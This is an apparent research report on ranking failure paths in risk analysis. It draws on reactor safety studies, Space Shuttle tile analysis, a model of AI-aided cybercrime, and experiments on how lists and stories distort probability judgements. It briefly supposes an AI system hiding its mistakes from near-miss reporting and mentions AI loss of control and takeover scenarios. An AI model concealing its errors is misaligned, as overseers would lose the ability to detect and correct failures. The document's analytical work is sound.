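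Dependence also determines how much ruling out one path lowers the risk. Ruling out one of the ten paths lowers it only from 52% to 48% if they are independent, but removes all of it if they are ten descriptions of the same path. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen complains that many people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He is more concerned about the power that such systems would give to whoever has them, and about how much easier they would make it to create dangerous technologies.

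When the paths share a cause, that cause may be decisive even though no single path is. In the third row, blocking one of the ten paths lowers the risk only from 31% to 30%, while halving the chance of a careless world lowers it to about 16%.

Some measures that make one failure path less likely make another more likely. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of control over powerful models. Governments can make misuse harder by restricting access to trusted groups, but this concentrates power in those groups. Wide access has the opposite effects. A forecaster who considered only misuse would overstate the benefit of restrictions and might recommend a measure that raised the total risk.

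## Whether a few paths carry most of the risk

Cowen and Soares argue about how many paths lead to catastrophe but don't measure how much of the danger each one carries. Engineers have calculated this for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle, and in December 2025 SaferAI published a first attempt for cybercrime that uses AI. In both engineering cases, a small part of the system mattered far more than its size or reputation suggested. The AI study found nothing comparable, though it addressed a somewhat different question.

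### Small leaks instead of large ones

In the 1960s, American regulators judged a reactor by whether it could withstand a list of "credible" accidents. They concentrated on a large break in the pipes that carry cooling water, because the fuel stays hot after a reactor shuts down and can melt without water.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, put probabilities on such accidents. A team of more than 50 people, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, used fault trees and event trees to estimate how likely accidents were at two plants and how much harm they would cause. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a country with 100 such reactors could expect one core melt every 200 years on average.

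The ranking of causes was more surprising than the total. In *WASH-1400*, a history published by the NRC, Bartel (2016) explains that large pipe breaks mattered less than people had thought and small leaks mattered much more. A large break lowers the pressure, so automatic systems can flood the core with low-pressure pumps. Those pumps are of little use after a small leak because the pressure stays high, and more depends on the operators. The study also drew attention to human error and to "transients", disturbances such as a loss of outside power.

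WASH-1400 found that accidents were more likely than experts had expected but that most would do less harm. A forecaster can therefore get two different rankings from the same study. A sequence that often melts the core but leaves the radioactive material inside the containment building could rank high as a cause of core melts but low as a cause of deaths.

An earlier estimate, made in the 1960s by a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, was badly wrong. It put the chance of a catastrophic accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission attributed the error largely to common-cause failures.

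### The Lewis review and the missing fires

In 1978, a panel chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed WASH-1400 for the NRC. The panel praised its use of fault trees and its map of accident sequences. But it found that WASH-1400 badly underestimated the uncertainties, and that the executive summary claimed far more than an analysis of two reactors could support. The panel also criticised the weather model, the optimistic assumptions about evacuation, the treatment of earthquakes and fires, and the inadequate modelling of human error, which WASH-1400 had helped to show was important.

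In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically. Lewis told the commissioners that the uncertainties were too large for him to say anything useful about civilian reactors. When the first estimates came out in 1974, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission had compared the chance of a major accident to drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that anyone can calculate poker odds exactly.

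A ranking of paths can still be right when the total is wrong, if the error affects every path by about the same proportion, but it may be wrong if a path is left out. In March 1975, between the draft and final versions of WASH-1400, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. The operators could not monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs to shut it down safely. The final report added an estimate for a similar fire in an appendix, but fuller studies of fire risk came later.

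Analysts can calculate a path's share only of the risk they have modelled. Suppose small leaks account for 60% of the risk in a model that leaves out fires and earthquakes. If fires and earthquakes together added as much risk as everything in the model, small leaks would account for 30% of the total.

### What WASH-1400 foresaw of Three Mile Island

Two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps in the secondary cooling system had failed, and so had their backups. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps that the reactor needed.

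This was a small leak made worse by human error, and WASH-1400 had drawn attention to both. The containment building also held most of the radioactive material, as the study had predicted for severe core damage. But Bartel points out that the study's model had no sequence in which operators turned off the pumps because they had misread an instrument. WASH-1400 modelled the Surry plant in Virginia, which had a different design of steam generator, so the sequences can't be compared directly.

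Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis panel, said 40 years after WASH-1400 that it had missed no important accident sequence. His claim is defensible if a sequence means a broad category, such as a small leak followed by a failure to keep the core covered, but wrong if a sequence includes the particular mistake the operators made. The broad category would have been enough to decide whether to spend money on large pipes or on operators and small leaks, but redesigning the control panel would have required knowing the mistake.

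Knowing about an important path doesn't guarantee quick action either. WASH-1400 also identified the loss of all alternating-current power as a serious danger, but the NRC did not adopt a rule on it until 1988.

### A small share of the Shuttle's tiles

After seals in a booster rocket failed and caused the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA invited Elisabeth Paté-Cornell to study some part of the Space Shuttle. She chose the more than 20,000 tiles that protected it from the heat of re-entry. Ruvinsky (2003) reports in *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* that Paté-Cornell expected NASA to work hard on the seals and wanted to look for the cause of the next disaster.

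Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1994), in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, divided the Shuttle's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for the tiles in each:

1. that a tile comes off, because of a poor bond or a hit by debris
2. that neighbouring tiles then come off too
3. that hot gas burns through the exposed skin
4. that the burn-through destroys a system the Shuttle needs to land

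They found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk. The average critical tile carried about 32 times as much risk as the average tile outside this group. Some critical tiles were not in the hottest areas, so a temperature map alone would have missed them.

Risk is concentrated in a few paths partly because the probabilities along a path multiply, so moderate differences at each step become large ones at the end. A tile that is three times as likely as another to come off, and three times as likely to cover a vital system, carries nine times the risk if the other steps are the same.

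NASA already inspected 10% of the tiles in detail before each flight, and the finding meant technicians could start with the ones that mattered most. Better bonding of the critical tiles and better insulation on the fuel tank and boosters, which shed debris at launch, could have reduced the tile risk by about 70%.

However, *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) attributes only about 10% of the total risk of losing a Shuttle to the tiles. The critical tiles therefore carried only about 8.5% of the total risk, even though they dominated the risk from tiles, and the recommended improvements would have removed about 7% of the total.

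There was some evidence that risk was concentrated elsewhere in the Shuttle too. After Challenger, NASA's list of critical items, whose failure could destroy the vehicle, grew from 2,369 entries to 4,686. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe two pilot studies, one of the auxiliary power units and one of part of the main propulsion system, which found that a small number of the listed items accounted for most of the risk. The studies also found important failure scenarios that NASA's earlier analyses had missed. Components outside the most critical grade could contribute as much as 30% of the risk, because several likely failures can together be more dangerous than one unlikely failure with no backup.

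### How closely Columbia followed the model

The Shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Carnegie Mellon Today's *Paul Fischbeck's Study Alerted NASA that Disaster Could Result* is typical of the early coverage, when investigators were looking at foam that had struck tiles under the left wing. Fischbeck's tile study seemed to have identified that path to failure in advance. But the study only partly matches the physical cause that the accident board later gave, as published by Spaceflight Now.

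| | Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck's model | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Debris | Mainly insulating foam from the fuel tank | Insulating foam from the fuel tank |
| Part damaged | Tiles glued to the Shuttle's skin | A reinforced carbon panel on the front edge of the left wing |
| Result | Hot gas burns through and destroys a vital system | Hot gas enters the wing through the hole |

Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, acknowledges that the study generally did not examine the carbon parts. Keeping the foam on the tank would have saved Columbia, while a better bond on every critical tile would not have, because the foam endangered both the tiles and the carbon parts. A measure against a shared cause can work even when the forecaster is wrong about what happens next.

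NASA acted on some of the advice. Kennedy Space Center used the map of critical tiles for its inspections. Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that Paté-Cornell also heard that Marshall Space Flight Center had reinforced the foam's attachment, while Johnson Space Center saw no reason to change its tile procedures. The problems had included at least one technician spitting into the glue to make it set faster, which could weaken the bond.

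The estimate of total risk was less stable than the advice. The original study put the risk of losing a Shuttle because of its tiles at about one in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought this was too high and asked a contractor to redo the analysis. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of tiles with weak bonds. Only one had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to one in 3,000. Two more tiles then came off, and the estimate rose back to about one in 1,000. Paté-Cornell argues that weak bonds were the better warning sign, because technicians had found enough of them to support an estimate before any tile was lost.

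Even a good model left the outcome of a single flight very uncertain. After the accident, Paté-Cornell told the Los Angeles Times (*Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process*) that NASA's assessment of the foam strike had been acceptable, though she would have qualified it a little. She thought the strike made an accident somewhat more likely, but she would not have called the flight doomed.

### Nine models of AI-aided cybercrime

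*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, tries to quantify one kind of AI risk, as the reactor engineers did for reactors. It estimates how much economic damage attackers would do in a year with and without useful help from AI.

The team started from the combinations of attacker, target and type of attack described earlier in this report. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, they reduced these to nine scenarios, from fraudulent messages sent by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

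These rules make the work manageable, but they limit what the results can show about how concentrated the risk is. An attack with no precedent would probably not make the list, however dangerous. The nine scenarios also don't cover all cyber risk, so adding them up wouldn't give the total needed to work out each one's share.

For each scenario, the team multiplied four factors:

- the number of attackers
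- the number of attempts each makes in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a successful attack

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the total would rise fivefold, to about $51 million, even though no single increase would look alarming by itself.

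The results partly fit this pattern. With the best AI systems of late 2025, estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate was significantly higher still for an AI system that could reliably complete every task in the two hacking tests the team used. None of the four factors was the most important across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse. Three of the 14 categories of attack step gained more from AI than the rest, but the gains varied widely within each category.

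The seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team had already excluded scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. Murray and colleagues describe all the results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that other experts could identify which estimates they disagreed with.

### Human experts and language models

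The estimates came from two sources. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, the team ran a modified Delphi study. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For each of the roughly 50 combinations of factor and AI ability, every expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop run by skilled forecasters and gave a second set of estimates.

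The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Some answers suggest that the task was hard. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the starting value without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Running such a study for all nine scenarios would have taken far more of the experts' time, so the team also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where the two methods can be compared, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

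Because the risk model multiplies the factors, these differences compound. If a forecaster halves the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, the total falls to an eighth. The human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the language model's.

The language model's estimates agreed with the experts' on the chance of success but were lower for the other three factors. If the same was true in the scenarios that no expert panel estimated, the results would understate how much of the increase comes from more attackers, more attempts and greater damage, and one of those could be the main cause without appearing to be. The finding that no factor dominates may therefore partly result from the method, as may the flat ranking in the survey by Saeri and colleagues.

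### What carries over to AI

Reactor analysts had the advantage of knowing each plant's design, working with parts that changed little for decades, and having records of how often pumps and valves failed. A follow-up to WASH-1400 in 1990 drew on more than 15 years of new data and found that the plants were safer than the original study had estimated. Even so, a model of one pressurised-water reactor did not fully describe an accident at another. When reviewers for the NRC later compared risk studies of four more plants, they looked for the dominant causes at each plant as well as any general lessons.

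An AI system may be out of date before analysts have finished studying it. Murray and colleagues therefore tie their estimates to test scores instead of particular systems, so that anyone can look up the estimated risk when a better system appears. This is sensible as long as the tests measure the right abilities, but neither of the two tests covers the ability to deceive people, which several of the attacks require. The estimates also have no higher level once AI systems can complete every task.

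Forecasters could make up for some of the missing history by collecting near misses, as doctors have done. Paté-Cornell describes an Australian system in which anaesthetists reported problems anonymously after operations. Researchers used its data to estimate the rates of seven events that could start a fatal accident. Two of them, a disconnected breathing circuit and a failure to ventilate the patient, made up 72% of the total. That figure is a share of these events, not of deaths, but it gave the researchers a starting point without waiting for many patients to die. Near misses would be less informative about an AI system that hid its mistakes.

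The bigger difference is that an attacker, unlike foam, can choose where to strike. Suppose an attacker can choose among three targets and would succeed 30% of the time against the first and 10% of the time against each of the others. An attacker who knows this will always choose the first, so all the risk is on one path. If the defender cuts the chance of success there to 15%, the risk halves. But cutting it from 10% to 5% achieves nothing, because the attacker will switch to another target, where the chance is still 10%. The largest path is still the right place to begin, but more work on it stops helping once it is no easier than the next one. The remaining risk then looks evenly spread because of the defence.

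For terrorism, Paté-Cornell and a student, Seth Guikema, built a model with two linked diagrams, one for the terrorists' choices and one for the US government's. The model required estimates of what each terrorist group wanted, what it knew, and what people, materials and money it had. A similar model of AI misuse would require the same estimates for criminals and hostile states, and a model of loss of control would require them for the AI system. Analysts would have to revise the ranking of paths whenever either side changed its plans.

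## What lists and fault trees do to probability estimates

Forecasters who lack records of past failures have to ask people for probabilities, and people usually answer while looking at a list or a diagram, whose layout can change their answers. In experiments, people tend to give too little probability to causes that a list leaves out and too much to causes that it divides into several rows. Either error can make the wrong failure path look dominant.

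### A car that won't start

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, each with more specific causes beneath it, and a catch-all branch called "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused, and their answers had to add up to 100. The instructions included a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

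Two other groups saw "pruned" trees, with three of the six named branches removed. Anyone who accounted for the missing branches would have added their share to "all other problems". The table gives the college students' average answers, as reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
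|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

("Correct" here means consistent with the answers of the students who saw the full tree.)

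The first pruned tree left out branches that had accounted for 39 percentage points, but the catch-all branch gained only about 6. The rest went to the other remaining branches. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although nobody had new information about batteries.

The three remaining branches grew by similar proportions, so the battery kept roughly the same lead over the fuel system. A forecaster with an incomplete list might therefore rank the listed risks correctly but badly overstate the top risk's share of the total. The branches of the second pruned tree grew less evenly, with the ignition system's share more than doubling and the share for mischief growing by less than half.

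In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also rated starting failures overall as less likely than people who saw the full tree did. A short list of AI risks could similarly make catastrophe as a whole seem less likely.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 16 mechanics who saw the first pruned tree gave "all other problems" 21.5%, but they should have given it 44.1% to match the 13 who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to the catch-all branch, compared with only 16% for the students. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still moved less than half of what they should have.

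Nobody in these comparisons checked the answers against repair records. The results therefore show that people who saw different diagrams gave conflicting estimates, but not which diagram produced the most accurate ones.

### Splitting a branch in two

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how finely the trees divided the causes. Adding or removing detail beneath the branches made little difference. But when they split one branch into two, people thought it more important.

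Experts' estimates can therefore depend on which level of a catalogue they judge. If they estimate a share for each subdomain in the MIT repository, a domain with many subdomains tends to get a larger total share. The number of subdomains listed under each domain may not affect them much if they estimate shares for whole domains instead.

### Why the catch-all branch gets too little

One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The word "battery" reminds people of flat batteries and corroded terminals, while "all other problems" reminds them of very little. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo favoured this explanation in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, their 1988 study of managers.

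There are at least two other possibilities. The categories may be ambiguous, so that someone who thinks of a loose wire but finds no ignition branch counts it as a battery problem. Or people may assume that whoever drew the diagram included every major cause.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They used cover stories to make the tree more or less credible, and they studied separately how people think of causes and how they sort them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to the error wherever a tree's designers could not remove it. Trust in the diagram explained none of the error. Ambiguity could be worse for AI than for cars, because AI risk categories overlap so much.

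Asking people to think of more causes before they estimate can increase, rather than reduce, their neglect of causes that don't come to mind. Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who had to come up with many reasons for a failure gave the catch-all branch a smaller share than people who had to come up with only a few. Finding many reasons was hard, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed.

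The effect depended on how much people knew about the subject. Those who knew less relied on how easy it felt to recall causes, while those who knew more relied on the causes they recalled. More knowledgeable people also made a smaller error with pruned fault trees, but they still made one. Asking for extra causes is therefore more promising for a security specialist judging cyberattacks than for a generalist judging every AI risk on a list.

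### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person can call to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

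P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each.

"Unpacking" a description means replacing it with a list of its parts. This usually increases its support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them easier to picture. Suppose "a catastrophic attack using AI" has a support of 2 and "no such attack" has a support of 8. The judged probability of an attack is then 20%. If a survey instead asks about "a catastrophic attack using AI to make a pathogen, break into a power grid or control weapons", the support might rise to 3, which would raise the probability to 27%. Unpacking the other side, by listing ways the world might avoid an attack, would lower the probability.

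The theory also predicts that when people judge two possibilities, one of which must be true, their probabilities will add up to about 100%, but that with three or more the total will exceed 100%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments supported these predictions, and professionals show a similar effect. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff at large international accounting firms judged the likelihood of events at an audit client. Splitting one hypothesis into four that together covered the same possibilities more than doubled its judged likelihood.

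This complicates any survey that asks about risks one at a time. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the probabilities added up to far more than 100%. The number of rows may have contributed to this, along with overlap between the risks.

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) cites evidence that it lowers the estimate when the list consists of one unlikely case and a remainder. "Misuse of AI, by a bored teenager who causes a famine or in any other way" might therefore seem less likely than "misuse of AI".

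There is also a rival explanation for totals above 100%. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes them to random errors in memory. In its model, people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting how many fit, but they misread each case with a small probability, d. If the true probability is p, the average estimate is

(1 − 2d) × p + d

If d is 5%, an event with a true probability of 10% gets an average estimate of 14%. The estimates for ten such events, exactly one of which must happen, would add up to 140% instead of 100%. Two events with true probabilities of 50% would each still get an estimate of 50%, which fits the finding that estimates for pairs add up correctly.

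Both explanations imply that a longer list inflates the total of separate estimates. If the memory explanation is right, adding more experts wouldn't help, because their errors don't cancel out. Errors can raise a small probability further than they can lower it.

### The pull towards equal shares

Survey designers could avoid inflated totals by requiring answers to add up to 100%, as in the car experiment. The categories would still affect how people divide the 100%.

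Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every category an equal share of the probability, then adjust the shares to fit what they believe, but not by enough. Their estimates therefore stay too close to equal shares, an effect known as partition dependence.

A small change of wording can shift people's probability estimates. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes an experiment in which researchers asked about the same event in two ways. When they asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, people seemed to consider two possibilities, and their answers drifted towards 1/2. When they asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, people considered seven days, and their answers drifted towards 1/7.

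In five studies, Fox and Clemen found partition dependence both for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, a field that relies on such estimates, were susceptible too. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of the early experiments with 603 Americans and mostly found the effect again, though it was weaker than in the original work.

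Fox and Clemen argue that availability and ambiguity can't fully explain their results, but a pull towards equal shares can't fully explain the car experiment either. With four categories, an equal share is 25%, so the pull could have lowered the estimate for the catch-all branch from 46.8% towards 25%, but not below it. The students gave the branch 14%, and the mechanics also gave it less than 25%. Something else must have lowered their estimates, probably because the missing causes didn't come to mind.

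### Four kinds of misuse and one loss of control

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe a judgement as a mixture of what a person believes and an equal share. For a list of n rows, this gives

judged share = w × believed share + (1 − w) × 1/n

where w is the weight on the person's own belief.

Suppose a forecaster believes that loss of control accounts for 50% of catastrophic AI risk, misuse for 30% and everything else for 20%. If w is 0.6, equal shares get 40% of the weight. In a list with these three rows, loss of control gets 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 33.3%, or about 43%, and misuse gets about 31%.

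Now suppose the list divides misuse into four rows, for biological attacks, cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance. Each of the six rows gets an equal share of 16.7%, so the four misuse rows together get 66.7%. The forecaster's estimate for misuse as a whole rises to 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 66.7%, or about 45%, and the estimate for loss of control falls to 37%.

| | Belief | Three rows | Misuse in four rows | Loss of control in four rows |
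|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 30% | 31% | 45% | 25% |
| Loss of control | 50% | 43% | 37% | 57% |
| Everything else | 20% | 25% | 19% | 19% |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The largest source of risk changes with the layout, even though the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. If the forecaster considers the four kinds of misuse equally dangerous, each gets about 11%, so a reader who compares single rows could see loss of control, at 37%, as more than three times as large as any of them. Splitting a category can inflate its total while making each part look minor.

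The size of the effect depends on w, the weight given to equal shares. In this example, misuse overtakes loss of control only if w is above about 29%. An expert with firm views might be well below that, but few people have firm views about how an AI catastrophe would happen, and the evidence on knowledge suggests that the pull toward equal shares is strongest where people know least.

Real lists are often lopsided in this way. Three of the four specified risks in the European Code mainly concern what people might do with a model, and the fourth is loss of control. Anyone who used the list to divide up the total risk, which the Code doesn't ask companies to do, would start by assigning 25% to loss of control.

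### What reduces the distortion

Choosing experts who know the subject helps, as both Ofir's experiments and those of Fox and Clemen found, but it doesn't remove the problem. Another option is to ask how many cases out of 100 have a given cause, since Tversky and Koehler found that totals were less inflated when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. But the car experiment asked about frequencies, and people still neglected the missing branches.

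Analysts can also correct the answers afterwards. Clemen and Ulu's method relies on the idea that subtracting one answer from another cancels the pull towards equal shares. Suppose the forecaster in the example answers yes-or-no questions, so each answer drifts towards 50%. With the same weights as before, "misuse or loss of control" gets 68%, and "loss of control" alone gets 50%. The difference, 18 points, is the part of the answer that reflects the forecaster's belief about misuse. Similar subtractions give 30 points for loss of control and 12 for everything else. Scaled up to total 100%, the three figures become 30%, 50% and 20%, which are the forecaster's original beliefs.

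This works perfectly only because the example assumes the pull is equally strong in every answer. Clemen and Ulu developed their method for continuous quantities and report preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to surveys that experts complete online or in a workbook. Its model also corrects for the influence of each expert's earlier answers, which could matter in a long questionnaire about AI.

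None of these corrections can add a risk that nobody listed. A simpler check is to give half of a panel one list and the other half a list that divides the same risks differently. If the two halves disagree about which risk is largest, the ranking is not yet reliable enough to guide spending.

The AI risk models of cybercrime by Murray and colleagues cover nine scenarios. Experts estimated factors within a scenario and did not have to divide 100% among the nine, which removes the pull towards equal shares. However, the models have no catch-all branch for attacks outside these scenarios.

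They used a language model in place of most of the human experts, which raises the question of whether such models make the same errors. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested two AI systems on questions unrelated to AI risk, asking separately for the probability of each of three labels, exactly one of which applied. Jev's probabilities added up to 114% on average, much as support theory predicts for people, while Qwen3.8-27B's added up to only 71%. A forecaster who replaces a panel of experts with a language model would therefore need to test that model before correcting its answers, since a correction designed for people could make them worse.

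## What detailed stories do to probability estimates

Stories can distort probability estimates in either direction. People often judge a detailed story more likely than the event it ends with, although it can't be. But if a forecaster splits the same story into stages, estimates the probability of each and multiplies them, the result can be far too low. Either error can hide which failure path dominates, by making a vivid path seem to contribute too much of the risk or a path with many stages too little.

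### An invasion of Poland

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would break off relations that year.

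An invasion and a break in relations together can't be more likely than a break in relations alone, because every future that contains both contains the break. The forecasters still gave the combination more than three times the probability. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, called this error the conjunction fallacy. They found it in other forecasts too, including some by Canadian students.

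| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union break off relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they break off relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise sharply, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |

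(The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

Tversky and Kahneman thought that the added cause changed the question people were answering. People find it easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion than how likely both are to happen, and the first estimate raises the second. Someone who reads a story in which an AI race leads to a loss of control may likewise judge how dangerous a race would be without allowing for the chance that no race occurs.

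As in the car experiment, the conflict doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, so the lower figure could also be the mistaken one. The mention of Poland may have reminded forecasters of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked, much as support theory would predict. Anyone who gives that route 0.47% should give the break itself at least 0.47%. A scenario can therefore improve a forecast by revealing a neglected route, as long as the forecaster also raises the estimate for the final event.

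Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. This matters for identifying dominant paths, because a takeover that unfolds through five plausible steps makes a better story than an accident that any of 50 obscure faults could cause, even if the two are equally probable.

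Small changes to a question can reduce the error. In another of their experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster could imagine 100 possible futures and count how many contain an AI race, then how many of those end in disaster. These changes may help less with questions about an unprecedented catastrophe than with questions about heart attacks.

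### Too many ways for Canada to break up

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from political experts, tested what happens when forecasters consider many stories at once. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes one exercise from Tetlock's book, from around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Experts first estimated how likely Canada was to break up. They then gave probabilities to many detailed scenarios that combined election results for the separatist party, the referendum result, the state of the economy and the level of ill feeling.

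The answers to the simple question added up to 100%, as they should, but the probabilities for the detailed scenarios added up to 158% on average.

The experts who usually forecast best had the most trouble with detailed scenarios. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate in the main study, but their probabilities for the detailed scenarios added up to 209%. They probably found each new story believable because they were used to seeing the case for opposing outcomes.

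Tetlock's experts then had to adjust their answers to total 100%, but this did not return the foxes to their original forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying united. After reading the detailed scenarios, the forecaster's estimates total 90% for the break-up scenarios and 119% for the others. Scaling everything down to 100% leaves a break-up at 43%, more than twice the original estimate, because the scenarios inflated the less likely outcome by a larger proportion.

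According to Collins, the exercise lowered the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level and did not make the hedgehogs more open-minded. The test was severe because the experts had to assign a probability to every branch. A team that uses stories only to find possible failures would avoid that step, though it would still have to estimate probabilities eventually.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

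But people who learn to use scenarios can become more accurate. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, ran an experiment within a forecasting contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In the contest's first year, which began in September 2011, they randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

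Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against overpredicting change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%. Probability training taught people to look up base rates (how often similar events had happened), average several estimates and extend existing trends. It also warned them against overconfidence and ignoring base rates.

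Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between each forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

| Forecasters and timing | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
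| Alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. In the table, scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had the least news, and made almost no difference in the middle weeks. Forecasters who worked alone but could see other people's estimates showed a similar pattern. Probability training helped in all three periods. In the second year, the team kept probability training and dropped scenario training.

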